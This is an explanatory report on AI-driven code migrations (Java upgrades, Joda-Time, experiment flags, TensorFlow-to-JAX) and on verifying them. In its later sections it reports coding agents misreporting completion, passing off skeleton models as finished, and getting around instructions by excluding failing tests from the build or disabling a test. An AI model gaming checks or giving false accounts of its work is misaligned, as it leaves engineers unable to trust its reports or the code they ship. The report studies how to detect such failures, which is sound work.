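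That agent's instructions allowed it to stop as soon as the build and tests passed, and they did not mention libraries. Adding one sentence about updating dependencies tripled the rate of maximal migration, so the low figure reflects the instructions as well as the model's ability. Looking up versions helped further because some libraries had new releases that were not in the model's training data.

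Liu and colleagues also tested a weaker rule that required only that the code compile, without the tests. The success rate for minimal migration rose from 71.67% to 97.67%, an increase of 78 projects out of 300. A firm using AWS's compile-only definition of a successful upgrade could therefore report nearly every project as finished when more than a quarter did not meet the minimal definition.

Even the minimal definition depends on how good the tests are. The median project in the full collection has only two test cases, and the researchers set aside another 4,814 projects with none. They require no minimum test coverage, whereas FreshBrew limits how much coverage an upgrade can lose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests never run a line, a passing build shows only that the line compiles.

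These rates don't apply directly to Amazon's applications, which use the company's own libraries and build system. The 300 projects are also harder than usual. On a broader sample of 283 projects from the full collection, the method that updated dependencies first achieved maximal migration for 72.79%. Newer models may do better.

Among the 300 projects, those in which the basic agent failed to achieve maximal migration had an average of 7.4 modules, or separately built parts, compared with 2.4 for those in which it succeeded. The average number of lines of code was about the same in both groups. A firm planning a migration campaign could use the number of modules to help predict which applications will need more manual work.

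### An upgrade that meets only the minimal definition

Suppose the invoicing team runs its program as a web service built with Spring Boot, a popular Java framework. Its Maven settings include these lines after the upgrade:

```xml
<parent>
  <groupId>org.springframework.boot</groupId>
  <artifactId>spring-boot-starter-parent</artifactId>
  <version>2.7.18</version>
</parent>

<properties>
  <java.version>17</java.version>
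</properties>
```

The only edit is to `java.version`, which was 1.8, another name for Java 8. Spring Boot 2.7 works with both versions of Java, so the service builds and its 12 tests pass.

| Condition | Invoicing service | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Build and tests pass on Java 17 | All 12 tests pass | Yes |
| Compiled files use Java 17's format | Format number 61 | Yes |
| Test names are unchanged | The same 12 names | Yes |
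| No fewer tests run | 12 before and 12 after | Yes |
| Dependencies are at their latest major versions | Spring Boot is at version 2, and the list requires version 3 | No |

This is a complete minimal migration. If the team's goal was to stop running Java 8, the migration is finished. But if Spring Boot 2 stops receiving security fixes, the team will have to upgrade the service again.

Spring Boot 3 requires at least Java 17, so the team could not have adopted it with an older version of Java. Changing the framework's version number probably won't be enough, because Spring Boot 3 uses new names for some standard Java components. For example, any file that checks incoming data with the old `javax.validation.Valid` must now import `jakarta.validation.Valid`.

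AWS shows the same edit in a 2026 example that moves an application from Spring Boot 2.0.5 to 3.5.14. The tool also replaced `javax.security.cert` with `java.security.cert`. A search-and-replace that changed every `javax` to `jakarta` would have incorrectly produced `jakarta.security.cert`.

A maximal migration also goes out of date. Liu and colleagues set their list in November 2024, so the service would pass the fifth condition with Spring Boot 3. AWS already offers a migration from Spring Boot 3 to version 4, so the service would fail that condition under a list made today. A firm that adopts this definition needs to record the date of its list along with the result.

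### The replacement for Amazon Q

AWS is retiring the version of Amazon Q Developer that runs inside programmers' editors. It closed new sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will end support on 30 April 2027, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. Kiro, a newer coding tool, replaces it for everyday programming. Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that AWS now directs customers to a separate product, AWS Transform, for Java upgrades.

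AWS (2025) introduced AWS Transform custom, the relevant part of that product, in December 2025. It can upgrade projects that use any build system, while the original preview handled only Maven. The current Java upgrade also includes "dependency modernization" for Spring, database drivers and other common components, which brings it closer to a maximal migration, though AWS doesn't promise that every library will reach its latest major version.

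Internal libraries still need special attention, and AWS suggests in its catalogue adding an instruction such as "Update all internal library dependencies to versions compatible with Java 17". The firm still has to check that the agent has done this correctly. A sample configuration in AWS's *custom workflows* runs `mvn test` and `mvn verify`, which would cover the first of MigrationBench's conditions. A firm could add the other four to its own validation script.

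AWS Transform custom can also run without asking a developer for input, according to an AWS guide to Java upgrades. This makes it easier to upgrade hundreds of applications in one batch, but it removes the step where an Amazon Q user had to accept the edits, so the firm has to review them at another point. In the Spring Boot example, the edits stay on a separate branch until a developer merges them. AWS also describes a pilot stage, in which teams try a transformation on sample projects before using it widely.

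Amazon has published little more about its own Java upgrades since 2024. A December 2024 Business Wire press release repeated the figures of 4,500 years and "tens of thousands" of applications. In a 2026 account of AWS Transform's first year, AWS reported that the product had processed more than 4.5 billion lines of code, which could include code from projects whose upgrades failed.

*Epistemological Debt* covers Amazon's wider use of AI tools. In November 2025, two senior vice presidents signed a memo that made Kiro the recommended tool inside the company. After Amazon's shop went down for about six hours in March 2026, the company disputed press reports blaming AI for that and other incidents that month. It said only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and AI-written code had caused none of them. These incidents are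 not evidence that the Java upgrades went wrong. Amazon doesn't appear to have published how many of its remaining Java systems it has upgraded since August 2024, or how many upgraded systems still run old libraries.

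## Finding old code that remains in use

Some old code survives a migration because engineers still need it. In Google's Joda-Time migration, engineers added conversion functions wherever migrated code exchanged dates with code that still used the old library. These functions are shims, like `DateConverter` in the invoice example, and someone has to remember to remove them.

### Converters in the Joda-Time migration

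Joda-Time appears thousands of times in Google's code, far too many to change at once. Wright explains that the largest change a company can make in one step shrinks as its codebase grows. With more engineers, someone else is more likely to edit one of the files before the change is submitted, and running all the affected tests becomes harder. The Joda-Time team therefore split the work into parts, and the code in one part often shared dates with code that nobody was ready to change.

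Suppose the invoicing team moves `dueDate` to java.time, but another team's reminder program still expects a Joda-Time date. The invoicing team can convert the date as it hands it over:

```java
reminders.schedule(DateConverter.toJoda(Invoices.dueDate(issued)));
```

The reminder team can then migrate when it has time. A class needs no converter if it uses Joda-Time only internally, because no other code uses those dates.

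If the reminder team later changes `schedule` to accept only java.time dates, the invoicing line above will stop compiling and someone will remove the converter. But other programs may call `schedule` too, so the team might add a version for the new type and keep the old one, which would forward its calls to the new one. Wright calls such forwarding functions "invaluable" for moving users gradually. If the old version stays, the invoicing line still compiles, and the program needlessly converts its date from java.time to Joda-Time and back.

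The tests pass throughout because the reminder still goes out on the right day. The converter behaves the same whether the team plans to remove it next week or has forgotten about it, so the team has to write down the plan to remove it. A useful record would give the converter's location, the code that made it necessary, the team that owns that code and the condition for removal, which here is that `schedule` accepts java.time dates.

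*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* describes no such record and no step for removing converters. But Google gave the model a helper class of conversion functions and told it to use them instead of writing its own. If the model followed that instruction, a search for references to the class would list the remaining conversions, though someone would still have to work out which ones could be removed. Searching for files that mention both date libraries would find many of the converters that the model wrote on its own.

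Removing a converter can also take more than deleting a call. Joda-Time has an `Interval` type for a period with a start and an end. java.time has no equivalent, so Google replaced it with a range between two instants. The range has to include the start and exclude the end, as an `Interval` does. If an engineer gets these boundaries wrong, a payment made exactly at midnight on the first of the month could count in two months or in neither.

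In a 2020 book chapter on deprecation (the planned removal of old systems), Google warns that an old system and its replacement can come to depend on each other while both are running, which makes either one harder to remove.

### Cleaning up experiment flags

Google had a better starting point for its experiment flags, because the system that runs its experiments tracks every flag. It can list the stale ones, whose values haven't changed for a long time. Suppose the invoicing team ran an experiment that gave some customers 60 days to pay instead of 30:

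```java
static LocalDate dueDate(LocalDate issued, Flags flags) {
    if (flags.getLongPaymentTerms()) {
        return issued.plusDays(60);
    }
    return standardDueDate(issued);
}

static LocalDate standardDueDate(LocalDate issued) {
    return issued.plusDays(30);
}
```

The experiment succeeded, and the flag is now true for everyone. Applied to this code, Google's cleanup would go as follows:

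1. Find the references to the flag. The method that reads a flag takes its name from the flag, so a text search for `getLongPaymentTerms` will find them.
2. Replace the call with the flag's fixed value, which gives `if (true)`.
3. Simplify the condition, so that the method always returns the 60-day date.
4. Delete the code that can no longer run, including `standardDueDate`, which nothing calls any more.
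5. Delete or update the tests for 30-day terms.
6. Check that every instance of the flag has gone, build the code and run the tests.

Only this much is left:

```java
static LocalDate dueDate(LocalDate issued) {
    return issued.plusDays(60);
}
```

The model needs the flag's correct fixed value. If someone gave it `false` by mistake, it would keep the 30-day rule and delete the 60-day rule along with its tests. The resulting code would build, pass the remaining tests and contain no trace of the flag, so a reviewer should check the value against the experiment system.

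Hand-written rules can do much of this work. Corchero and colleagues cite PolyglotPiranha, a rule-based tool that deleted 210,000 lines of dead code in one industrial deployment. Google already had a rule-based tool for C++, but it missed some cases, and the team wanted something that worked in any language.

The tests were the hardest part because they usually don't read the flag from the experiment system. Instead, the developer makes up a value, perhaps in a variable called `longTerms`, and passes it to the code under test. A search for the flag's official name won't find that variable. Google therefore gave the model the production files and their tests together and asked it to mark any test variable that had a similar name and was used where the code expected the flag. In response to a second request, the model deleted the flag from all the files.

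A final search for the official name would miss a leftover `longTerms` for the same reason. Google doesn't explain how its check for remaining instances works. The build will catch some leftovers, because a test can't pass `longTerms` to a method that no longer accepts it.

Tests that cover several flags are even harder. Suppose a second flag moves weekend due dates to the following Monday. One test turns the long terms off and the weekend rule on, then uses an invoice issued on Thursday 1 May 2025. Thirty days later is Saturday 31 May, so the test expects a due date of Monday 2 June.

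After the cleanup, the program allows 60 days and returns Monday 30 June, so the test fails. If the model only changed the expected date to 30 June, the test would pass even if the weekend rule was broken, because that date is a Monday. Deleting the test would also remove the check. A better repair is to change the invoice date in the test to 6 May, which makes the 60th day Saturday 5 July.

Google relies on such tests to fail, then lets the model try a fix or leaves it to a reviewer. The team says these cleanups are very difficult for people too, and lists them as future research.

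### Searching for leftovers

The table lists the main checks for old code, roughly from weakest to strongest. Blocking new uses doesn't find old code, but without it the results of the other checks soon go out of date.

| Check | What it can miss | Who reports using it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the old name | Names that a program puts together as it runs; code generated during the build | Google, for experiment flags |
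| Search for imports and references | Class names in settings files; links made while the program runs | Google, for IDs and Joda-Time; AWS, in a migration it offers customers |
| Delete the old library, rebuild and run the tests | Code that no test runs; copies that other libraries bring in | Google, as a general practice |
| Block or discourage new uses | Existing uses; additions by exempt projects | Google; HubSpot |
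| Record what runs | Code that runs rarely; programs that produce no logs | Google; Bloomberg; HubSpot |

A text search works best when it covers the whole codebase, because a converter like `DateConverter` may be in a different file from the code that uses it. The engineer also has to know which name to search for. Corchero and colleagues point out that Python code imports the pillow package as `PIL`, so a search of the source files for "pillow" could miss every use. Bloomberg built a company-wide list that matches the names in the code to the packages that supply them.

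A reference search can trace the methods that call `DateConverter`, and so find code that depends on Joda-Time without naming it. But it can miss uses of a class through reflection, which lets a running program load a class by name. If a settings file contains `org.joda.time.LocalDate` and the program loads the class named there, a reference search probably won't find the name, but a text search that includes settings files will. Both will miss it if the program assembles the name from several pieces.

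These gaps matter more when someone is about to delete the library than when they are estimating the work. Google reports in its deprecation chapter that it gets much of the information it needs to start and run a removal by searching the code.

### Deleting the old library

If the invoicing team removes Joda-Time from its project settings, the build will fail at `DateConverter`, even if the team's records list that class as migrated. This check also covers code that a tool generates during the build, which a search of the stored files would miss. An engineer can remove the library in a private copy long before the migration ends and use the errors as a list of remaining work.

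The build may still succeed if another library brings in Joda-Time, so the team also has to check the full list of libraries that the project loads. A program that loads Joda-Time by reflection will build without it and fail only at runtime, so the team has to run the tests after the deletion. This is especially important in languages such as Python, where a missing library may cause no error until a program tries to import it.

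Google uses its company-wide test suite as the final check for remaining references to old code. To find programs that still use an old network service, it announces planned outages of increasing length and sees what breaks. It also occasionally renames internal parts of a system to find users who don't realise they depend on them.

Covey-Brandt doesn't describe Airbnb searching its whole codebase for leftover Enzyme code, deleting the Enzyme package or adding an automatic rule against new uses. A shared setup file that used Enzyme but wasn't on Airbnb's list of test files could still need the package after every listed file had reached "complete". Amazon doesn't appear to have described searching its own upgraded applications for old libraries either.

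OpenAI reports that Asana "fully removed" Enzyme, and during that work Asana found an even older testing framework that it had forgotten was still in its code. According to Gergely, Asana's estimate for doing the job by hand had included time to remove all traces of Enzyme.

### Stopping new uses

Google limits new uses of old code in two ways. When an engineer adds a call to code that Google is retiring, a tool called Tricorder shows a warning during review and suggests the replacement. It warns only about newly changed lines, because people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. Google's build system can also keep a list of the projects allowed to depend on an old library and reject dependencies from any others. An automatic tool removes projects from the list as they migrate.

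The list is the stronger measure because a project removed from it can't use the old code again without permission. It also provides a count of the projects that remain. But a project on the list can still add new uses, so the number of old calls may rise while the number of projects falls. Google found that warnings slightly reduce new uses but rarely persuade teams to replace the old ones.

HubSpot used gentler methods when it moved its tests off Enzyme. It restricted new dependencies on the framework and automatically commented on pull requests that added or removed Enzyme tests, noting when the last ones were removed. It let some packages keep using Enzyme, and it never blocked a build or release because Enzyme use had increased.

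HubSpot aimed to finish by the end of 2024 and removed its last Enzyme tests in February 2025. Comments alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Members of HubSpot's dedicated front-end testing team joined the teams with the most Enzyme tests for a week or two at a time, and often migrated three months' worth of tests in a few weeks. In early 2024, HubSpot also launched a central system for planning migrations, which replaced tickets that people had been updating by hand each quarter.

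### Recording what runs

HubSpot also had to count its Enzyme tests. Its engineers decided that analysing the source code would undercount them, because some tests were generated by other code and others called Enzyme through shared helpers or setup functions. A single line in a helper might serve 50 tests. The engineers therefore changed Enzyme to record each time a test used it to render a component.

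HubSpot found 508 packages that used Enzyme, of which 300 made 50 calls or fewer and 11 made more than 1,000 each. It started with the small packages so that the remaining old tests would be in as few places as possible. This kind of count works well for tests because a company runs most of them often, but it will miss a test that someone has switched off.

Norman (2023) describes Sensenmann, a Google system that finds unused code and proposes deleting it. Google records each time one of its internal programs runs. If a program hasn't run for a long time, Sensenmann sends the program's owners a change that deletes it and any libraries that no other program needs. When Norman wrote, the system was submitting over 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code.

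Deleting unused code can shorten a migration, since nobody needs to convert a program that no longer runs. But Google can't count test runs as use. Suppose every program has stopped calling `DateConverter`, but the converter still has its own test. Google's testing system would keep running that test, so counting those runs would make the converter appear to be in use indefinitely. Google's deletion tool, Sensenmann, tries to match each test to the library it checks, often by comparing their names, and delete the two together. It also keeps a list of code exempt from deletion, such as example code and programs that run where Google can't collect logs.

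The logs Norman describes show which programs ran, but not which parts. A busy invoicing program could contain a Joda-Time method that nobody has called for years, and Sensenmann would treat the whole program as live. To find such a method, the team could add a counter to `DateConverter` that ignores calls from tests. If the counter stays at zero, the code may be ready to delete, but the team should first ask the owners of any remaining callers whether those callers run only once a year.

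Bloomberg used production data at an earlier stage to plan its Python packaging changes. If a library appeared in both the source code and the production logs, the system gave the model the version already running to use. If it appeared only in the source, the system gave the model only its name, because the program might not need the library. The system normally left out libraries that appeared only in the logs, since most were dependencies of other libraries.

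The logs also showed which version of Python each program used and which scripts people ran. Different groups of Bloomberg's machines had different library versions, so a change that worked on one group could fail on another. Corchero and colleagues report that the production data eliminated this kind of failure. They don't describe checking the logs again after a migration, which could have shown whether any machines were still running the old package.

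### When the code owners don't decide

Old code also remains in use when nobody accepts the change that would replace it. Corchero and colleagues counted what had happened to Bloomberg's pull requests by 30 June 2026, at least two months after the system opened each one:

| Migration | Pull requests | Merged | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python packaging | 294 | 31 (10.5%) | 64 (21.8%) | 199 (67.7%) |
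| C++ build system | 2,039 | 698 (34.2%) | 165 (8.1%) | 1,176 (57.7%) |

The owners had made no decision on 1,375 of the 2,333 pull requests, or 59%. Neither migration had a deadline or fixed a security problem, and the teams had to spend time on changes that would mostly benefit the whole company over the long term. Better code from the model might not have helped much, since most of the changes were still waiting for a decision.

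The C++ changes were easier to accept because Bloomberg had already built and tested them, while the owners of a Python package had to deploy a change to find out whether it worked. But the C++ projects were also more alike, their campaign had started earlier, and an engineer supported the reviews part-time. Corchero and colleagues can't separate the effects of these differences.

For old systems that must be removed, Google's deprecation chapter recommends setting a deadline, having a specialist team do most of the migration work, and letting that team cut off anyone who hasn't migrated after enough warning. A deadline without the specialist team's help tends to annoy other teams and slow the removal.

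The old code may be gone even if a repository's owners rejected the pull request. Of the 34 Python repositories whose owners rejected Bloomberg's version and then migrated by themselves, 14 reused most of its changes. Developers often did this because they couldn't add their own corrections to the system's pull request, which Bloomberg now plans to allow. Teams may also eventually merge the changes they haven't decided on. They were still merging C++ changes at a steady rate two months after Bloomberg opened the last one, so the number of projects on the old build system has probably fallen since June.

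## Catching false reports of completion

Bloomberg could count merged changes from its repository records, but when an agent does a migration, the first record of the work is often the agent's own report. If the report overstates the work, the result is a false completion, a migration that appears finished but is missing required parts.

Coding agents often make inaccurate reports in ordinary programming. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, a user wanted a dropdown list in place of text boxes. The agent changed one form, built the program successfully and reported "All changes are in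 place", but the separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.

False reports don't seem to be declining as fast as other problems with coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which developers visibly objected to something an agent did, and found that 23% involved an inaccurate report. Episodes of developer objection became less frequent overall between September 2024 and April 2026, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew.

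Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but a team with limited time should probably check the reports of success first.

### Why a skeleton can pass the build

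Besides the layers that calculate its predictions, a machine-learning model needs a loss function, which measures how wrong the predictions are during training, and metrics, which engineers use to monitor it. In Google's move from TensorFlow to JAX, Nikolov and colleagues found that a basic single agent usually migrated the layers correctly but often left out loss functions, metrics and rules such as giving some training examples more weight.

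A build fails when code refers to something that doesn't exist. If the agent leaves out both a metric and the code that uses it, the build can still pass. The models also lacked tests that could have caught missing metrics.

Google first gave the single agent "playbooks", written guidance on coding style, the differences between the frameworks and the conventions of YouTube's models. Even with about 3,000 lines of this guidance, the agent still reported success on skeletons. Google then divided the work among three kinds of agent: a planner, an orchestrator and a coder.

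### From a plan to a finished step

The new system migrates a model as follows:

1. Kythe, the code index that Google also used for its ID migration, finds the files that the main model file depends on.
2. The planner drafts a plan, looks for gaps in it and asks for any further files it needs. It repeats this until it has a complete plan.
3. The plan starts with the parts that depend on nothing still in TensorFlow and works up to the whole model. Each step names the files to read and edit, and gives a condition that the finished code must meet. A step should need no more than a few hundred lines of new code.
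4. The orchestrator combines closely related steps and gives them to a coder, along with the relevant playbooks.
5. The coder writes the JAX code, builds it, runs tests and tries to fix any failures.
6. When the coder reports that it has finished, the system inserts another prompt asking it to confirm that the task is complete.
7. The coder summarises its changes, and the system passes all the summaries so far to the next coder.

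The plan makes it harder to pass off a skeleton as a finished model, because each part the skeleton leaves out should have its own step in the plan. An engineer can also read the plan before the coders start and notice if a part, such as a loss function, has no step.

However, the conditions can be weak. In the published sample plan, one step requires a file to contain a module called `FeatureSelection`. A coder could meet that condition with a module that has the right name and does nothing. The coder also checks whether it has met the condition, so an independent check would require a person or a separate program.

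If the planner overlooks a metric, no coder receives a step for it, so every step can be complete while the metric is missing. The orchestrator may also skip a step that fails. Nikolov and colleagues don't explain how a skipped step appears in the final result, but a team using such a system should mark the model as incomplete until someone has dealt with the skipped step.

The summaries carry a similar risk because each coder works from what earlier coders reported. If one wrongly reports that it has migrated the metrics, the next may rely on that claim without checking the files.

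### How the checklist judge works

To measure how much of each test model the agents had migrated, Google had people write a checklist of the features that the new version had to contain. A published sample has about 20 items, including "Cross-Entropy loss for classification" and "User embeddings are L2 normalized". The items describe what the model does without mentioning TensorFlow, so they don't depend on how either framework implements it.

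A language model acting as the judge then opens the main JAX file, follows the code into other files and decides whether each item is present. The score is the share of items it finds. The judge can't see the TensorFlow original, which prevents it from simply comparing the wording of the two versions. Google also hides the scores from the coders, so they can't repeatedly adjust their code to satisfy the judge.

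The judge and the coders both used Gemini 3 Pro, so they could be wrong about JAX in the same way. Once the scores were high enough, experts inspected migrated models and concluded that the checklist was a sound measure. Nikolov and colleagues don't report how often the experts disagreed with the judge on individual items.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether five language models could tell an AI agent's false reports of success from real ones in customer-service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with a checklist or the full requirements for the task. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished.

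Google's judge inspects the code and not the agent's account of it, so confident wording in a final report shouldn't affect its verdict. Names and comments in the code could still mislead it. For example, it might pass a function called `apply_label_weights` even if the function returned its input unchanged.

### Scores on six YouTube models

Nikolov and colleagues ran four versions of the system on six YouTube models, more than ten times each. The table gives the average checklist scores.

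| Model | Layers | Basic single agent | Single agent with all playbooks | Multi-agent system without YouTube playbook | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | About 20 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Small 2 | About 17 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Medium 1 | About 40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Medium 2 | About 40 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Large 1 | About 250 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
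| Large 2 | About 130 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

All the migrated code built successfully, including the versions that scored 0.09, so a progress report based on builds would have shown every model as 100% complete under all four systems.

If the checklist for the first large model had 20 items, the full system's score of 0.65 would mean that the judge found an average of 13 per run. The basic agent's 0.09 would mean an average of about two.

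Even a high score is hard to interpret because every item counts equally. On the same 20-item checklist, a model missing only its loss function would score 0.95, though nobody could train it properly without one. A model missing only a metric for occasional users would get the same score and might still make good predictions.

The playbooks improved the results only when Google also divided the work among multiple agents. Adding the YouTube playbook to the multi-agent system raised its average score from 0.59 to 0.78, although Google had produced that playbook from just two models that people had already migrated. Giving a single agent all the playbooks made no statistically significant difference, and that agent scored lower than the basic agent on both small models.

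The multi-agent versions took three to five times as long to run. The extra time may not be worthwhile for small models, where the full system's lead over the basic agent was not statistically significant. It makes more sense for large models, where the basic agent left out most of the checklist.

### Did self-review eliminate missed steps?

The full system left out 35% of the checklist items with one large model and 41% with the other, although Nikolov and colleagues write that the extra prompt "effectively eliminates missed steps".

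Both statements could be true if the planner had left those features out of the plan, or if the coders completed the steps in too little detail. In either case, a coder could truthfully confirm that it had done its assigned task, but the prompt can't have ensured that the whole migration was complete.

The experiment also can't show how much the prompt helped, because the four versions differ in their playbooks and in whether they have a planner and an orchestrator. Google published no comparison of the same system with and without self-review.

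Asking the model a more specific question might catch more false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports written by agents, along with records of the agents' work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them. A detector that used the same model to check for particular kinds of mismatch found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. In both tests, the model checked other agents' reports, so the figures may not apply to an agent reviewing its own work.

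For a JAX migration, engineers could give the LLM a list of every loss function and metric in the original and ask for the file and line where each one now appears. A script could then check that those lines exist. The first large model has about 400 metrics, so even a rough count before and after would give engineers a good idea of whether many were missing. They would still have to examine any difference, since one JAX function might replace several in TensorFlow.

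### Errors that a checklist can miss

Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect checklist score doesn't guarantee correctness. One of their examples is Leaky ReLU, a common calculation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. By default, TensorFlow multiplies negative numbers by 0.3, while JAX multiplies them by 0.01. If a coder uses the JAX default, an input of −2 will produce −0.02 where the old model produced −0.6. The judge could still tick a checklist item that requires Leaky ReLU.

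Their sample JAX code correctly sets the number to 0.3, but it appears to get another detail wrong. To discourage large weights (the numbers a model learns), the TensorFlow version adds a penalty during training of 0.0001 times the sum of one layer's squared weights. The JAX version halves the sum and also includes other learned numbers that the original left out.

If the squared weights add up to 100, the TensorFlow penalty is 0.01. The JAX version adds only 0.005 for the same weights, plus something for the other numbers. The listing illustrates the two frameworks and isn't production code, but it shows how easily a reader can miss this kind of mistake. The JAX version would probably pass a checklist item asking for a penalty on large weights.

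### Comparing the old and new outputs

Engineers can look for such errors by copying the same weights into both models, giving them the same inputs and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a small rounding error, the migration may contain a mistake. In the Leaky ReLU example, an input of −2 would produce outputs that differ by 0.58. The comparison would not reveal the different training penalties, because they affect predictions only after the models have trained.

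Where engineers compare the outputs also matters. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) used this method on models moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, another machine-learning framework. One model's last step converted its results into probabilities, and the differences almost disappeared there. Comparing the numbers before that step would be a more sensitive test.

Google's two accounts give numerical comparison very different prominence. On the company blog, Rogers and Ranganathan write that the system checks each unit of code by searching for the largest error between the old layer and the new one. They describe this as "mathematically verifying functional equivalence". In the technical paper, Nikolov and colleagues explain why they couldn't rely on numerical comparison as their main measure:

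- A test written in advance has to know the names and inputs of the new model's functions, and specifying them all took a lot of work.
- Copying the weights and other stored values between frameworks can be as hard as the migration itself.
- TensorFlow and JAX perform some calculations slightly differently, so a small difference doesn't always mean that the migration has failed.

Instead, they told the coders to write and run their own comparisons. The comparisons didn't always succeed, but they often helped expose other faults, such as data of the wrong type or shape. The blog may be describing these comparisons of individual layers or a method Google added later. Neither account gives the number of layers that passed or the largest difference Google allowed.

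The search that Rogers and Ranganathan describe uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes an input in the direction that increases the error. If it tests the faulty Leaky ReLU with an input of −1, the outputs are −0.3 and −0.01, a difference of 0.29. Moving the input to −2 doubles the difference, so the search quickly finds the fault.

If the search starts at 2, both versions return 2. They also agree on slightly larger or smaller inputs, so the search has no direction to follow and may stop with an error of zero. Trying many starting points makes this less likely, and real layers take many numbers at once. But a search that finds no error can't prove that none exists. It is good evidence that the two versions are equivalent on the inputs it tried, which is a weaker claim than the one on the blog.

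### Using the old model as the standard

When a coding agent writes its own test comparing the old and new code, it may write one that is too easy to pass. *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (Liang, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Google team addressed this in a migration from PyTorch to JAX. Their system first runs the old code and saves its weights, inputs and outputs. The tests load those saved values, so the agent can't make up a convenient expected answer.

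Liang and colleagues tested the method on 11 parts of neural networks. With detailed instructions and repeated debugging, but no saved outputs, 73% of the new parts compiled but only 27% gave numbers that matched the originals. They call this a "false sense of success". Their full system, which used saved outputs and a few worked examples, reached 91% on both measures. They added the outputs and the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

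The team also had people check the migration of ten whole repositories. They rated the migration of DETR, an object-detection model, 100% complete but only 57% numerically equivalent. Seven of the other nine were at least 93% equivalent.

Newer models still have this problem. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 63 migrations from PyTorch to JAX. The best agent without special migration tools, which used Claude Opus 5, scored 0.927 for having the right structure and working without PyTorch, but only 0.670 for matching the original's calculations and 0.741 for behaving the same way in longer runs. The longer runs include training, so they can reveal faults that a single prediction would miss, such as the wrong penalty.

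Feng and colleagues also remove PyTorch from the test machine and disconnect the machine from the network, so an agent can't pass by wrapping the old model in JAX code. This is the same approach as deleting Joda-Time to find `DateConverter`.

Asking an agent to keep going doesn't reliably finish the migration. When Feng and colleagues gave the best agent another round, its overall score fell from 0.676 to 0.628, and its results got worse on 22 of the 63 tasks. When they used a more structured process that compared the new code with the running original between rounds, the same agent and model got worse results on only two tasks in the second round.

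That process records each property as established, violated or not established. A migration tracker could use the same three labels. If a coder can't get its numerical comparison to run, the tracker should label equivalence as not established, even if the new code builds and the coder has reported success.

### FreshBrew's checks for Java

Java projects often have tests that engineers can run before and after an upgrade, so engineers don't need a new checklist each time. FreshBrew, the benchmark from May and colleagues, uses those tests and allows coverage to fall by no more than five points. It includes only projects whose tests ran at least half the code, because coverage would be a weak check in a project with few tests.

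The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, on upgrades to Java 17:

| Requirement | Share of projects | Approximate number out of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 79.8% | 182 |
| Also passes all the original tests, unchanged | 63.2% | 144 |
| Also loses no more than five percentage points of test coverage | 52.3% | 119 |

Counting every project that compiled as a successful upgrade would have added 63 successes. After the tests were run, 25 projects still failed on coverage. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and made only one attempt per project, so current models may do better. The differences between the compilation, test and coverage results are more useful here than the success rate.

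May and colleagues describe three cases in which an upgrade appeared to pass. In one, two tests failed on Java 17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the project's settings to exclude them from the build. In another, GPT-4.1 edited a test so that it wouldn't run on newer versions of Java. The prompt had told the agents not to delete tests or comment them out. Both agents complied but still stopped the tests from running.

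The third case involved no tampering. After o3-mini upgraded a program, the part that tracked order shipments failed to load. The program caught and logged the error, so the test still passed, and the agent accepted the result. The drop in coverage showed that some of the code had stopped running.

MigrationBench's count of the tests that run would show that Gemini had excluded two tests, even in a large project where losing them barely changed the coverage. It would miss the shipping fault, because the same number of tests ran. A team can collect the test count and the coverage from the same test run, and should also search the logs for new errors.

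## What people still review and how changes reach production

At Google, an edit that passes every automatic check still needs a person's approval before it enters the codebase, and someone may then have to decide how to release it. The table lists the main decisions that people still made in the published migrations.

| Decision | Published case | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Does an ambiguous location need an edit? | Left-over locations in Google's ID migration | The developer running the migration |
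| Is the model's edit right, or does part of it have to come out? | Google's ID migration | The developer running the migration |
| Can the change enter the codebase? | Google's ID, JUnit and Arm migrations | The code owners, or a central group for low-risk Arm changes |
| How should a test that covers several flags work after one flag has gone? | Google's flag cleanup | The reviewer, if the model can't repair the test |
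| How quickly should the change reach users? | Google's two most widely used IDs and its largest Arm services | The engineers responsible for those systems |

### Who wrote the code in the ID migration

Three developers ran Google's ID migration and submitted 290, 251 and 54 of the 595 code changes. The 306 reviewers came from 149 teams in 37 offices. Ziftci and colleagues sort the changes by who edited them:

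| Who edited the change | Code changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 214 | 35.97% |
| Model, then a person | 229 | 38.48% |
| Person only | 152 | 25.55% |

Google's headline figure, that the model generated 74.45% of the code changes, combines the first two rows, so it includes 229 changes that people edited further. Of the 443 changes the model started, 48% were committed without human edits, compared with the 79% Amazon reported for its quite different Java upgrades. People still read and approved all of Google's model-only changes.

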